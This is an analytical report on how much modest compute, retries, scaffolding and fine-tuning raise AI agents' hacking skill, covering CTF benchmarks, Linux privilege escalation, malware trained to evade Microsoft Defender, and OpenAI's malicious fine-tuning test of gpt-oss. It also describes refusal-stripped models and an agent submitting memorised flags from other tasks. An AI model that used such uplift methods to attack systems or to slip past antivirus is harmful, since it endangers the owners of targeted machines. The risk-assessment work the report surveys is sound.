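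Based on the failure counts, the agent had solved 81.4% of the tasks after ten attempts with rewritten prompts and 80.6% after ten with the original prompt. Retrying the original prompt alone gave a 39% relative gain over the baseline. Rewriting's lead was largest after five attempts, at 0.9 of a task, and shrank to 0.3 after ten. Wei and colleagues report that ten attempts reduced unsolved tasks by 58.6% with rewriting and 53.6% with plain retries, but more than half of that difference comes from the different starting counts in the table.

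Plain retries are also cheaper. If 33 attempts at each of the 36 tasks take eight GPU-hours, one attempt at one task takes about 24 seconds on one H100 and costs about 3 cents. An attempt with a rewritten prompt costs about 7 cents, partly because the model has to write the revision. Ten plain attempts at every task would use about 2.4 GPU-hours, or $11, and reach nearly the full 40%. The real cost would be lower, since an attacker stops working on a task once it is solved.

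The benefit of retrying does fall quickly. Wei and colleagues cite a formula from earlier work on repeated attempts, which can be written as

success rate after k attempts ≈ exp(−a · k^(−b))

with a and b positive. Setting a to 0.54 and b to 0.40 gives 58% for one attempt, 75% for five and 81% for ten, very close to the measured rates. The second attempt added 10 percentage points and the tenth less than one.

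None of this is available against a stateful target, so the attacker is left with longer attempts, self-training and a better workflow. By the failure counts, the best of these added about 8 percentage points. Wei and colleagues conclude that, on small budgets, the main risk comes from what an attacker can do during an attack, typically against targets that can be reset.

### How much a 36-task test can show

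If an agent attempts each of n tasks once and solves a share p of them, the standard error of its score is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

For p = 0.58 and n = 36, the standard error is 0.082, or about 8 percentage points. A single run that scores 58% is therefore compatible with a true success rate from about 42% to 74% on puzzles of this kind.

The error has two sources, which Wang (2025) calls prediction noise and data noise in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*. Prediction noise comes from the randomness in a model's attempts. Data noise comes from the particular set of tasks in the test, since another set from the same source might have been easier or harder. Averaging over many attempts reduces prediction noise but not data noise.

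Wei and colleagues ran the agent 12 times per task by default, which removes most of the prediction noise. They calculated confidence intervals by resampling those attempts while keeping the same 36 tasks, arguing that the range of difficulty was constant across their experiments. The intervals therefore indicate how well the results would repeat on these 36 tasks. They are too narrow to show how the agent would do on other tasks, which is what matters to anyone worried about real targets.

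Comparing two versions of an agent on the same tasks is more reliable than either score alone, because a hard task is hard for both. The headline gain comes from such a comparison. Extra attempts can't undo a success on the first attempt, so the gain on each task is between 0 and 1, with an average of 0.23. Its variance is at most 0.23 × 0.77, or about 0.18, so the standard error of the average gain is at most √(0.18/36), or about 7 percentage points. The gain is clearly real, but on another set of similar puzzles it could plausibly be as low as 9 points or as high as 37.

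By the same logic, an agent with 15 tries will do at least as well as it did on the first, so only the size of the headline gain was in doubt.

The smaller differences are less certain, because a 36-task test can't reliably rank rewritten prompts against plain retries when they are 0.3 of a task apart, or show whether self-training helped. Wang found that prediction noise usually exceeds data noise when models are compared on the same questions, so more attempts per task would make such comparisons more precise even without new tasks. For claims about budgets, *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) recommends taking one model's finished attempts at a benchmark and working out what it would have achieved had they been cut off at a lower budget.

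### A higher score without training

Others had already scored well above 81% on InterCode-CTF before Wei and colleagues published. In *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*, Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues (2024) solved 81 of 85 tasks, or 95%, without training a model. They used two closed OpenAI models, GPT-4o to choose the commands and the stronger o1-preview to plan the approach, and allowed five attempts per task.

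The improvement came from a better scaffold. With the benchmark's original scaffold, GPT-4o solved 26 of the 85 tasks with one attempt at each and 43 with ten attempts. Turtayev and colleagues gave it more security tools, the full history of its actions, a planning step, more rounds, and an instruction to reason before each command. With these changes, and with GPT-4o also doing the planning, it solved 79 tasks with five attempts. Its score thus rose from 51% to 93% with half as many attempts, a larger gain than any in the Princeton study.

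The two studies are not directly comparable because they used different models and tasks. Turtayev and colleagues tested on nearly the whole benchmark, while Wei and colleagues used 36 of its tasks. People spent weeks improving Turtayev and colleagues' scaffold by hand, whereas the Princeton agent had to improve without human help. An attacker who wants to avoid a closed model's safeguards also can't simply substitute GPT-4o for Qwen. Still, the comparison suggests that Qwen's 58% reflects its scaffold as much as the model, and that a skilled person could have raised it without changing the weights.

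Some of the 95% may reflect memorization. Turtayev and colleagues noticed that an agent based on an older model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, sometimes submitted flags from other tasks when it got stuck. When they asked an agent to submit flags without solving the tasks, it got nine right. Seven took only one or two turns, which they saw as a sign that the tasks were simple. In another case, an agent used a website address from a different task and found that task's flag. They concluded that OpenAI's training data probably included part of the benchmark, but that most of the improvement was genuine. Wei and colleagues' test draws on the same public puzzles, so Qwen may have seen some of them too.

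### The case for a lower bound

Wei and colleagues chose eight GPU-hours because it was very little, and they present their results as showing only a small part of what an attacker could do. An attacker could give the agent a web browser, read its failures and correct the prompts by hand, use a stronger model as a teacher, or train the agent with reinforcement learning instead of having it imitate successes. The attacker could also combine methods, such as retrying with an improved workflow. The researchers deliberately excluded some of these options and left others to future work.

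This is a good argument for the setting they tested. Someone with the same model, similar puzzles and unlimited retries could surely do better than 81%, as the result from Turtayev and colleagues suggests. It also supports Boyi Wei's broader point that a model has a "bubble" of risk, made up of all the changes an attacker could make within their budget, and that a single test score measures only one point inside it.

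The 40% figure is much weaker as a lower bound for other settings, because a relative gain depends on the agent's starting score. An agent that starts at 58% can gain at most 72%, since the score can't exceed 100%. A newer model that already solves 90% of the puzzles can gain at most 11%.

Harder tasks cause the opposite problem, because the agent solves few of them. On Cybench, which has professional-level challenges, Wei and colleagues' unmodified agent solved an average of 2.6 of the 40 tasks per run, and raising the limit from 20 rounds to 30 made no difference. On NYU CTF it solved 6.5 of 200 with 20 rounds and 6.8 with 30. More attempts raised the scores on both benchmarks, but Wei and colleagues reported results for prompt rewriting, self-training and workflow revision only on InterCode-CTF. Self-training would have had few successful trajectories to learn from on the harder sets.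 One run through the 200 NYU CTF tasks yields six or seven on average, compared with the 33 they got from 54 easier tasks.

That was a limit of the model they used, and current models are far stronger. *Beyond Success Rate* found that success on Cybench rose with the money and tokens spent per task, though unevenly. A fixed budget can therefore still improve results on harder challenges if the model is good enough to use it.

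### Follow-up studies in 2026

Three studies from 2026 pursue the same idea of letting an agent improve from its own failures, and all three leave the weights alone.

Nordio and Lotto (2026), in *Evaluating Context Segmentation in Locally Deployable SLMs for Cybersecurity CTF Tasks*, tested guided retries on a modified version of InterCode-CTF. They used two small models from Google's Gemma 4 family, compressed to run in less than 6 gigabytes of memory, so an attacker would need only an ordinary computer. After a failed first attempt, one copy of the model reads summaries of what has been tried and writes instructions for another copy, which starts over. The larger model solved 39% of the tasks this way, compared with 41% for five plain attempts, but used about a third fewer tokens. The smaller model solved 19% with guidance and 25% with five plain attempts. Its guided result was also worse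 than that of three plain attempts, which used fewer tokens. Guidance seems worthwhile only when the model is good enough to diagnose its own mistakes.

On harder tasks, plain retries stop helping sooner. *CyberEvolver* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested four large models with publicly accessible weights or interfaces on NYU CTF, on a set of simulated break-ins and on a set of real software flaws. Going from four attempts to 16 raised the success rate by only 1.4 percentage points on average. The study then let the agent revise its whole scaffold after each failure, including its prompts, its handling of tool output and its library of techniques, while keeping several competing versions. With at most 16 attempts per target, this beat 16 plain attempts by an average of 13.6 points and used 17.5% fewer tokens. The success rate of one model, Kimi K2.5, rose from 39.6% to 54.7% on NYU CTF.

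Fan and colleagues also tested a method closer to the Princeton study's prompt rewriting, in which the agent keeps a written playbook for each target and updates it over 16 tries. With Kimi K2.5, this method scored 3.6 points higher than plain retries on NYU CTF and 7.5 points higher on the software flaws when the agent received no description of them, but 6.1 points lower on the simulated break-ins. Rewriting text between attempts therefore did not reliably beat plain retries, while rewriting the program around the model helped in every comparison they made. However, rewriting the program requires a target that permits repeated attempts, as does the Princeton study's best result.

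In *SelfOp*, Ullah, Kaya and colleagues (2026) had the agent improve before the attack. It worked through fewer than 200 practice tasks, analysed its results and wrote a set of reusable instructions. They tested it on CyberGym, where an agent has to produce an input that triggers a known flaw in real software. The success rate of OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini rose from 38% to 55%, and the larger GPT-5.4's rose from 49% to 67.5%. Unlike Wei and colleagues, they allowed the agent some outside help. When it analysed its practice attempts, it could consult descriptions of the flaws and the patches that fixed them.

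The instructions also worked for models that hadn't written them. GPT-5.4-mini reached 65% with the set that GPT-5.4 had produced, 10 points more than with its own. An attacker could share such text files for free, and the recipients could use them without renting GPUs for training.

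## What have specialised hacking models gained from modest training?

Training on 33 successful trajectories did little to improve the Princeton agent. Other teams have gained more by training on hundreds or thousands of trajectories, usually from a stronger model, and sometimes by adding reinforcement learning. In the clearest case, Normann, Happe and colleagues (*Towards Reliable Local Security Agents*, 2026) more than doubled a small model's success rate at one hacking task with about $121 of computing. Gains in these studies tend to be largest on tasks that resemble the training tasks, and much of the improvement comes from copying the stronger model.

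### A small model trained for one task

Normann and colleagues, at TU Wien in Austria, chose Linux privilege escalation as their task. An attacker who already has an ordinary user account on a Linux computer tries to gain full control by becoming the administrator, known as root. The attacker might exploit a carelessly set permission, a reused password or a scheduled job that any user can edit. Each machine holds a secret that only root can read, and the verifier passes an attempt if the agent obtains root access.

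The team started with Qwen3 4B, an open-weight model from Alibaba with 4 billion parameters. They first trained it to imitate successful trajectories from DeepSeek V4 Flash, a much larger open-weight model, and then trained it further with RLVR. The training used computer-generated machines whose passwords, file names and other details differed from those in the test.

Each model attempted the 12 scenarios of an existing benchmark ten times each, and an attempt succeeded if the model gained root access within 20 rounds. The untrained model succeeded in 49 of 120 attempts, the model that had only imitated its teacher in 95, and the finished model in 112.

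| Model | Success within 20 rounds | Running cost per 1,000 successes |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, untrained | 40.8% | $4.14 |
| Qwen3 4B after imitation | 79.2% | $2.69 |
| Qwen3 4B after imitation and RLVR | 93.3% | $2.13 |
| Gemma 4 31B, untrained | 80.8% | about $12 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, the teacher | 99.2% | $4.69 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | $175.90 |

The finished model outperformed every other model the team tested that fits on one consumer graphics card, including Gemma 4 31B, which is nearly eight times its size. When limited to five rounds, it succeeded in 78.3% of runs, compared with 66.7% for Claude Opus 4.7, then a leading closed model from Anthropic. In an earlier study on the same scenarios, a professional penetration tester (someone paid to break into systems to find their weaknesses) solved about 75%, with roughly five minutes for each.

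The size of the gain depends on the instructions given to the untrained model. In a separate set of runs, Qwen3 4B succeeded 42.1% of the time before training with the team's detailed prompt and 21.7% with a minimal one. After training, it scored 90.0% and 88.3%, a gain of 48 percentage points with the detailed prompt and 67 with the minimal one. Some of what the model learned was procedure that an operator could have written into the prompt instead.

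### What the $121 covers

The training cost covers 52.9 GPU-hours at $2.29 each, or about $121 in total. Imitation took 6.7 GPU-hours and cost about $15. RLVR took the other 46.2, about 11.5 hours on four H100s, and cost about $106. At the October 2026 rental rate of $2.74 per GPU-hour, the total would be about $145.

Imitation improved the success rate far more per dollar than RLVR did. It added 38 points for $15, while RLVR added another 14 points for seven times as much. The imitation stage would have fitted within the eight GPU-hours allowed to the attacker in the Princeton study, but that attacker was not allowed a teacher to imitate.

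Normann and colleagues leave out the cost of collecting the teacher's trajectories, searching for good settings, training the versions they rejected and testing the results. The 2,000 trajectories used for training probably cost only about $10, since the teacher's successes on the benchmark cost about half a cent each. The rejected versions cost far more. The team trained four versions of the RLVR stage for more than three times as long as the one they kept. If the later training ran at the same speed, those four runs alone took about 616 GPU-hours, or $1,400. Anyone developing a method for a new task would face similar expenses, most of which someone repeating a known method could skip.

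The trained model recovers its $121 training cost after about 700 successes if the alternative is Claude Opus 4.7. It saves only a quarter of a cent per success compared with its own teacher, so recovering the cost would take about 47,000 successes. Its smaller size is a better reason to train it, since its weights take up about 8 gigabytes and the teacher's take up about 160. The difference in size matters to an attacker only if access to larger models is a real obstacle.

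### New examples and new kinds of weakness

Ten of the 12 test scenarios were new examples of weaknesses that had appeared in the model's training, and the model solved all ten in every run. It also solved an eleventh in every run. That scenario had no close match in training, but the untrained model could already handle it.

The twelfth involved Docker, a system for running programs in isolated containers. Normann and colleagues excluded this family of weaknesses from the practice machines. The model solved it in two of ten runs within 20 rounds, and in three of ten within 60. In the failed runs, it noticed that the account had access to Docker but failed to use that access to take control of the whole machine. Gemma 4 31B succeeded in all ten runs without special training, which suggests that the small model lacked background knowledge it could not gain by practising on other weaknesses.

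One scenario is weak evidence of how well the skill carries over to untrained families, but it shows how much the 93.3% depends on the mix of scenarios. If six of the 12 had come from untrained families, and the model had solved those 20% of the time too, its overall score would have been 60%.

More training on the same practice machines would not have helped. During RLVR, Normann and colleagues regularly tested four versions of the model on a separate set of generated machines. Each version's success rate on this set peaked at between 87% and 90% and then fell, while its success on the training machines stayed high. The version they chose fell from 90% to 87%, which could be chance with 100 runs per test. The worst fell from 90% to 75%, and often tried familiar attacks before looking for any sign that they would work. The team therefore kept an early copy of the model. Further improvement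 would probably have required more varied practice machines.

### The same scenarios without training

Two members of the TU Wien team had also tried to improve small models on these 12 scenarios without changing their weights. In *Enhancing Linux Privilege Escalation Attack Capabilities of Local LLM Agents*, Probst, Happe and Cito (2026) worked with two older open-weight models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Only Llama refused some requests, so they used an existing version with the refusals removed.

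At first, each model solved one of the 12 scenarios (8%). Probst and colleagues then improved the scaffold, for example by adding reference material and a checklist of places to look, and by making the models analyse each result before acting again. They also tried giving a one-sentence hint about which part of the system to examine. The better scaffold alone helped the small models only a little. With the hint alone, Llama solved one more scenario and Qwen solved no more. With both, each model solved eight scenarios (67%), because the scaffold supplied the knowledge it needed to act on the hint. OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o solved as many with the hint alone.

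These scores come from a more generous test than those of Normann and colleagues. Probst and colleagues allowed 40 rounds and reported pass@3 rather than pass@1. Normann and colleagues allowed 20 rounds, averaged over all runs and gave no hints about individual scenarios. Training clearly helped more when the agent had to find the weakness by itself.

The comparison also shows how quickly models have improved even without special training. Qwen3 4B succeeded in 41% of its runs before any such training, although it is about half the size of the two older models. Some of its advantage over them may come from the scaffold, but starting from a newer model can evidently provide a large gain with no special training.

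More general security training did not guarantee a higher starting score. Probst and colleagues also tested WhiteRabbitNeo, a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on cybersecurity topics. It too began at 8%, and it reached only 42% with the scaffold and the hint, though frequent timeouts may have lowered its score.

### Copying solutions to capture-the-flag challenges

CTF challenges cover a wider range of skills than privilege escalation, and training has raised scores on them by less. Zhuo and colleagues had two large open-weight models, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-Coder, attempt the 658 challenges in CTF-Dojo, and the models solved 274. The researchers kept at most two successful trajectories per challenge, dropped the longest ones, and used the remaining 486 for rejection-sampling fine-tuning of three smaller Qwen3 models.

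Zhuo, Wang and colleagues used no live challenges in their earlier study, *Cyber-Zero* (2025). They collected 6,188 solutions that competitors had published. One copy of DeepSeek-V3 then played the role of a competitor, while a second read the published solution and made up the responses a real computer might have given. This produced 9,464 usable trajectories.

The table gives pass@1 for the largest model, Qwen3-32B, and for DeepSeek-V3, the better of the two CTF-Dojo teachers. The last column counts every challenge equally.

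| Model | InterCode-CTF | NYU CTF | Cybench | All 323 challenges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, untrained | 65.9% | 4.7% | 5.0% | 22.0% |
| After 486 CTF-Dojo trajectories | 83.5% | 10.4% | 17.5% | 31.9% |
| After 9,464 Cyber-Zero trajectories | 82.4% | 13.5% | 17.5% | 33.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3, a teacher | 82.5% | 6.2% | 27.5% | 30.3% |

The CTF-Dojo training raised the number of solved challenges from about 71 to 103. Of the 32 extra challenges solved, 16 were high-school puzzles, 11 were university-level and five were professional. The Cybench score more than tripled, but the trained model still failed more than eight in ten of the Cybench challenges and about nine in ten of the NYU ones. The smaller models gained less, with overall scores rising from 13.3% to 18.9% for the 8-billion-parameter version and from 20.1% to 25.7% for the 14-billion one.

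The trained 32-billion-parameter model slightly outscored DeepSeek-V3 overall, although it scored well below it on Cybench. A student model can outscore its teacher because it is trained only on attempts that ended with the right flag. The teachers had several tries at each challenge, and for some challenges they could consult a published solution.

Scores rose fairly steadily as Zhuo and colleagues added training trajectories, with no sign of levelling off at 486. But the 14-billion-parameter model scored 19.8% after training on 100 trajectories, no better than before, which fits the Princeton result.

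Cyber-Zero shows that training a model to imitate example attempts can work without a functioning verifier. The researchers checked that each simulated attempt ended with the correct flag, but they took that flag from the published solution, and no command ran on a real machine. Qwen3-32B still gained 11.4 percentage points. Examples from live challenges were more useful, and the largest model did almost as well with one-twentieth as many of them. The larger simulated set's lead was clearer with the smallest model, at 23.2% to 18.9%.

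It is uncertain how much of this is hacking skill. In their Cyber-Zero study, Zhuo and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter model that another team had specialised for software engineering. The share of challenges it solved rose from zero to 16.7%, the largest gain among the eight models they trained. Before this training it failed even high-school puzzles, so it probably couldn't operate the scaffold properly, and some of its gain probably came from learning to do that.

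The Princeton study allows a rough estimate of what such training costs. Wei and colleagues used 4.3 GPU-hours to train a model of the same size on 33 trajectories for five passes. At that rate, two passes over the CTF-Dojo set, as Zhuo and colleagues did, would take about 25 H100 GPU-hours, or $70 at October prices. The Cyber-Zero set would take about 490 GPU-hours and cost $1,350. The true figures could be a few times higher, because the agents in these sets worked for up to 40 rounds and produced longer trajectories than those in the Princeton study. Neither estimate includes the compute used by the teacher models to generate the trajectories.

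### Learning from the verifier

None of the CTF results so far involve reinforcement learning. *Pentest-R1* (Kong, Hu et al., 2025) used it in both stages of training, starting with an 8-billion-parameter model and using two H100s.

In the first stage, the model trained on more than 500 walkthroughs, which are step-by-step accounts of how experts had broken into practice systems. It earned rewards for proposing commands similar to the expert's. In the second stage, it attempted InterCode-CTF challenges. It earned its main reward for capturing the flag and small rewards for commands that ran properly. Only the second stage used a verifier to check whether the model had completed the task.

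Kong and colleagues tested each stage separately on Cybench and on AutoPenBench, a set of 33 simulated break-ins of varying difficulty. The table shows the number of tasks solved in at least one of three attempts, calculated from their percentages.

| Training | AutoPenBench, of 33 | Cybench, of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 3 |
| Plain imitation of the walkthroughs | 1 | 3 |
| Reinforcement learning on the walkthroughs | 3 | 5 |
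| Reinforcement learning with the flag check | 3 | 4 |
| Both reinforcement learning stages | 8 | 6 |

Training with the flag check alone let the model solve two more AutoPenBench tasks, while training with it after fine-tuning on the walkthroughs let the model solve five more. The cold-start problem would predict this difference. The gain also carried over from high-school puzzles to a different kind of test. On Cybench, though, the model trained with the full method solved only three more tasks than the untrained model, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

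Imitation alone produced no improvement in Kong and colleagues' study, but it produced most of the improvement in Normann and colleagues' privilege-escalation study. The source of the examples may explain the difference. Kong and colleagues used accounts of human work and had a language model fill in the reasoning behind each command afterwards. Normann and colleagues used the actual reasoning of a model with the same tools as the student, so the student could copy it directly.

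Imitating human walkthroughs has worked elsewhere, however. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) lists Cipher, a 7-billion-parameter model that matched the general-purpose Llama-3-70B after training on 300 walkthroughs, and Penetron, which combined imitation with GRPO and outperformed models ten times its size. Both were compared with larger models that lacked the special training, so the results give little evidence of how they would compare with the best systems available.

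### A security product as the verifier

Antivirus software can also serve as a verifier. Kyle Avery, of the security company Outflank, trained a small open-weight model to write malware, using Microsoft Defender, the antivirus software built into Windows, to check its output. The model's malware evaded Defender about 8% of the time, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI malware can now evade Microsoft Defender*. The work took three months and cost about $1,500.

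In *Training Specialist Models*, a talk at the Black Hat security conference, Avery (2025) put the training costs at $250 and $1,100 and reported 69 hours on eight H100s, or 552 GPU-hours. Three months of a specialist's time would normally cost far more.

### Training on flaws in real software

CTF challenges and practice machines contain deliberately planted weaknesses. In 2026, several teams moved on to flaws in software that people actually use. The usual check runs an input on two copies of a program, one with the flaw and one with it repaired. The input passes if it crashes only the flawed copy.

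Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CyberFactory*, turned public records of such flaws into practice tasks. They had the open-weight model GLM 5.2 attempt the tasks with written guidance on how to analyse a flaw, kept the attempts that passed, and trained the 397-billion-parameter model Qwen 3.5 to imitate them. They tested it on CyberGym, the benchmark on which Ullah and colleagues had improved agents with written instructions. With an hour for each task, Qwen 3.5 solved 29.6% of the tasks before training and 58.1% afterwards.

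That gain of 28.5 points is the largest on real software in these studies, but an attacker could have got more than three-quarters of it by switching to Kimi K2.7, another open-weight model. Kimi K2.7 solved 51.7% under the same conditions with no extra training. The instructions that Ullah and colleagues tested gave GPT-5.4 a gain about two-thirds as large without changing any weights, although in a different setup.

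Yang and colleagues trained on 256 GPUs at once, so their budget was not small. If these were H100s, each hour would cost about $700 at October prices, more than the privilege-escalation model cost in total. Many of the practice tasks also came from the same public stock of software flaws as CyberGym, so the test measures how well the model handles new examples of familiar material. Crashing a program is only a first step towards controlling someone's computer, and the rest usually takes much more work.

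In *CyberForge*, a cheaper study, Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) trained models to repair software flaws. They inserted 1,034 flaws into 80 real software projects, collected a teacher model's successful work on them, and fine-tuned three sizes of Google's Gemma 4 on a single H200, a newer Nvidia processor with more memory than the H100. The goal was defensive, but unlike most of the attack studies, the design separates the effect of copying a stronger model from the effect of a model learning from its own successes.

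The largest model, with 31 billion parameters, repaired 58.0% of the 150 test flaws before training. After training on its own successful attempts, it repaired 64.7%. After training on successful attempts by OpenAI's stronger GPT-5.4-mini, it repaired 72.7%, nearly as many as GPT-5.4-mini did. Using the verifier to select the model's own successful attempts was enough to add 6.7 points, and using the stronger model's attempts raised the gain to 14.7 points.

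A stronger teacher also helped more on a second test, which used programming languages absent from the training tasks. The 31-billion-parameter model went from 12.2% to 14.8% after learning from GPT-5.4-mini, but only to 12.4% after learning from itself, because it had little left to learn from its own attempts. The 12-billion-parameter version had more to learn from GPT-5.4-mini's examples and gained more, going from 3.9% to 12.8%.

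Model developers now do this kind of training themselves. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes how the Chinese company Xiaomi used reinforcement learning to train its model to reproduce real software flaws, using a public collection of tens of thousands of confirmed cases. The company had to build a stricter check because a program can crash for reasons unrelated to the intended flaw, and a language model acting as judge gave different verdicts on the same input. An attacker who starts from a model like this benefits from that training without having to do it, but a small additional run would probably add less.

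## Why did a much larger budget add little to gpt-oss?

OpenAI assumed an attacker with a seven-figure compute budget when it tested how dangerous its open-weight model gpt-oss could become, but further training barely improved the model at hacking. Wallace and colleagues, who ran the test, attribute this to the model's existing compliance with hacking requests, the extensive reinforcement learning it had already gone through, and general weaknesses as an agent, which caused most of its failures. Their account is plausible but incomplete, because the team also had only 264 challenges to train on, many of them probably too easy to teach the model much, and more compute would not have fixed that.

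### The attacker and the test

OpenAI calls this kind of test malicious fine-tuning (MFT). The developer trains its own model to be as harmful as possible and measures the result before deciding whether to release the weights. OpenAI wanted to know whether gpt-oss could reach High capability, which its safety policy defines as the level at which a model significantly increases existing risks of severe harm.

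The imagined attacker understands machine learning, has good infrastructure for reinforcement learning and can collect training data in the harmful field, but cannot build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that training the larger, 117-billion-parameter version took 2.1 million H100-hours. At October 2026 prices, $1 million would rent 13% to 17% of those hours, and a budget near the top of the seven-figure range would cover them all.

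The seven-figure budget is the attacker's, and Wallace and colleagues do not report what their own runs cost. The study therefore shows what OpenAI's best methods achieved on the tasks it had, but not exactly how much capability a given sum buys.

The 264 training challenges were CTFs from public competitions, at high-school and university level, plus some without a difficulty rating. They ranged from codebreaking to attacks on websites and on running programs. The team trained gpt-oss on them with the same reinforcement learning system that OpenAI uses for its reasoning models. The team used Cybench to decide when to stop training and held back a set of professional-level challenges for the final test.

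### What the training achieved

On the professional challenges, the trained model scored slightly higher than the original, but the difference was within the error bars. It scored 3 percentage points below OpenAI's closed model o3, which OpenAI had judged well short of High capability in cybersecurity.

The team also used five simulated networks, four easy and one of medium difficulty, in which an agent has to chain several steps into a complete attack. No model completed any of them without hints, in 30 attempts at each. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI imply that some attempts with hints succeeded, but the company's model card reports no successes. The team had no human scores for comparison but expected a security professional to complete all five networks and solve most of the CTFs.

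Wallace and colleagues then tried other ways to raise the score. They fine-tuned gpt-oss to imitate successful attempts by a precursor of o3. When that didn't help, they had gpt-oss rephrase those attempts first, in case the other model's style was the problem, but that didn't help either. They also had the model propose several next steps at each point and pick the best. None of these methods added more than four percentage points.

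That left repeated attempts. To estimate how many an attacker would need, Wallace and colleagues fitted the formula

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

where p is the success rate of a single attempt and α describes how much each new attempt differs from earlier ones. If α is 1, the attempts are independent. If it is smaller, the model tends to repeat its mistakes. Suppose p is 7%. With α at 1, about 20 attempts would reach a 75% success rate, but with α at 0.5 it would take about 365. For gpt-oss on the professional challenges, the fitted curve gave 367.

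The exact number of attempts is unreliable because the formula treats every challenge as equally hard. If gpt-oss has no chance on more than a quarter of them, no number of attempts will reach 75%. The practical conclusion is more reliable. Wallace and colleagues think hundreds of attempts may be feasible for a well-resourced attacker working in private, for example on a copy of open-source code, but would deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system. The Princeton study's largest gains also came from retrying, so they have the same limitation on live systems.

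### OpenAI's explanation

The team explains the small gain in hacking by comparing it with biology, where its gains were larger. Most of the improvement in biology came from ending the model's refusals and giving it a web browser. Neither did much for hacking, because there were no refusals to remove and the browser rarely helped. The trained model didn't attempt to browse 74% of the time, and browsing turned up something useful only 4% of the time.

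Most failures had little to do with security. The model wasted time on slow commands, misunderstood the time limits on its tools and made errors using them. It also gave up on promising approaches too early, or guessed. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively in general agent skills, and Wallace and colleagues were not surprised that a further run on hacking tasks changed little.

### How well the explanation holds up

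The absence of refusals explains why one easy gain was unavailable. It doesn't explain why practice failed to make the model more skilled.

The choice of practice tasks may have mattered more. Under the usual forms of RLVR, a challenge changes the model's weights only if the model sometimes solves it and sometimes fails. The original gpt-oss already did well on high-school challenges, and OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on them because they are too easy to be informative. Many of the 264 challenges may therefore have contributed almost nothing. The simulated networks would have been no better as practice, since the model never succeeded on them without hints.

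An attacker who spent $1 million training on 264 challenges would have more than 1,000 GPU-hours for each one. The number of tasks would then be the limit, and repeating them risks the overfitting that Normann and colleagues saw in their privilege-escalation model. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training set was fairly small and had gaps. It covered cryptography well but contained no previously unknown flaws in real software.

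Specialised training has improved strong models when the practice material was better. Training on Yang and colleagues' practice tasks, which were built from real software flaws, nearly doubled Qwen 3.5's success rate. OpenAI later trained a closed model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, for security work. According to The Hacker News (2026), it beat the general-purpose GPT-5.6 Sol on a benchmark of exploit development. It did worse when it had to find a flaw in a body of code, demonstrate it and write it up. OpenAI attributed this to the model's reports, which were sometimes shorter and less detailed. Specialised training can therefore still improve a model that has had heavy general training, though the gains may be narrow.

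The team's third reason is that gpt-oss failed mainly as an agent, which may partly reflect the scaffold. A better scaffold can reduce trouble with time limits and tool errors, and Turtayev and colleagues greatly improved GPT-4o's performance by changing only the scaffold. Wallace and colleagues used a simple scaffold and tested one modest addition to it. They note that others have had more success with scaffolds that track progress and delegate work to several agents. A determined attacker would try those too, so the study probably underestimates the worst case.

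Noise could also be hiding a small real gain, because the error bars on the hacking tests are several points wide. Even these error bars are too narrow, because Wallace and colleagues, like the Princeton team, resampled only the attempts and not the challenges. The paper also labels them 95% intervals, but they are 90% intervals, since they run from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the resampled scores.

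Using pass@12 as the main score could also hide an improvement. Suppose the original model solves a challenge in 3 of 16 attempts and the trained model solves it in 10 of 16. Pass@1 rises from 19% to 63%, but pass@12 rises only from 99% to 100%. RLVR directly optimizes pass@1, so a gain would be most likely to appear there, and pass@1 matters a great deal to an attacker who gets one try at a live system.

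The comparison models matter less for this question because they don't affect how much gpt-oss itself gained from training. In hacking, the only outside comparison was o3. In biology, the team compared its fine-tuned gpt-oss with three open-weight models from Chinese developers that it had not fine-tuned. This makes those three models look weaker than they would be if an attacker fine-tuned them, and gpt-oss more dangerous by comparison. Fine-tuning them too would strengthen OpenAI's case for release.

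### Outside review

OpenAI was testing its own product, and its decision whether to release it depended on the result, so it asked three outside parties to review the method: METR, which evaluates AI systems; SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit; and the researcher Daniel Kang. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11.

METR (2025) made 17 recommendations and judged that OpenAI at least partly addressed the six it had marked as most urgent. However, OpenAI had asked for suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days, and it adopted only two of METR's six proposals for additional tests. METR also asked for clear criteria for High capability. OpenAI replied that it had set thresholds for biology in advance, but it did not share them, so outsiders cannot check how close the fine-tuned model came to meeting them.

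METR's remit also excluded some richer actors. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that heavily retrains the model for its own purposes and then publishes the weights. An attacker could then start from those weights, and the start-up, with no harmful intent, would have supplied much of the money and expertise.

### Biology without a quick check

Fine-tuning raised the biology scores more clearly. On the long-form questions that the released gpt-oss refused to answer, fine-tuning raised the score from zero to above the expert baseline. Across four further tests that Wallace and colleagues ran with SecureBio, the trained model scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than the open-weight DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

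The fine-tuned gpt-oss still fell short of experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, although the team had included training material for this skill. On one such test, no model reached the expert baseline of 54%. On a harder test built from unpublished procedures, every model scored below 36.4%, the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. Such mistakes are often obvious only to people who have done the work, which also makes training material for them hard to write.

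Biology lacks an inexpensive real-world check, which limits this kind of training. A hacking agent that captures a flag is rewarded for something close to what an attacker wants, but in biology the trainer can only reward good answers on paper. A higher score may mean that the model has become better at reasoning about laboratory work, or only that it has learned which answers earn marks, and a program can't quickly tell which. Most of the team's biology tests were also harmless stand-ins for the steps that might hold an attacker back, so a higher score is even less direct evidence that the model would help with a real project.

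Retrying is also less useful for laboratory questions than for hacking, where an attacker can make a dozen attempts and keep the one that worked. With a dozen different answers to a laboratory question, there is no verifier to pick out the right one. Wallace and colleagues found that taking the most common answer instead did not improve the score on a multiple-choice test of hands-on biological knowledge.

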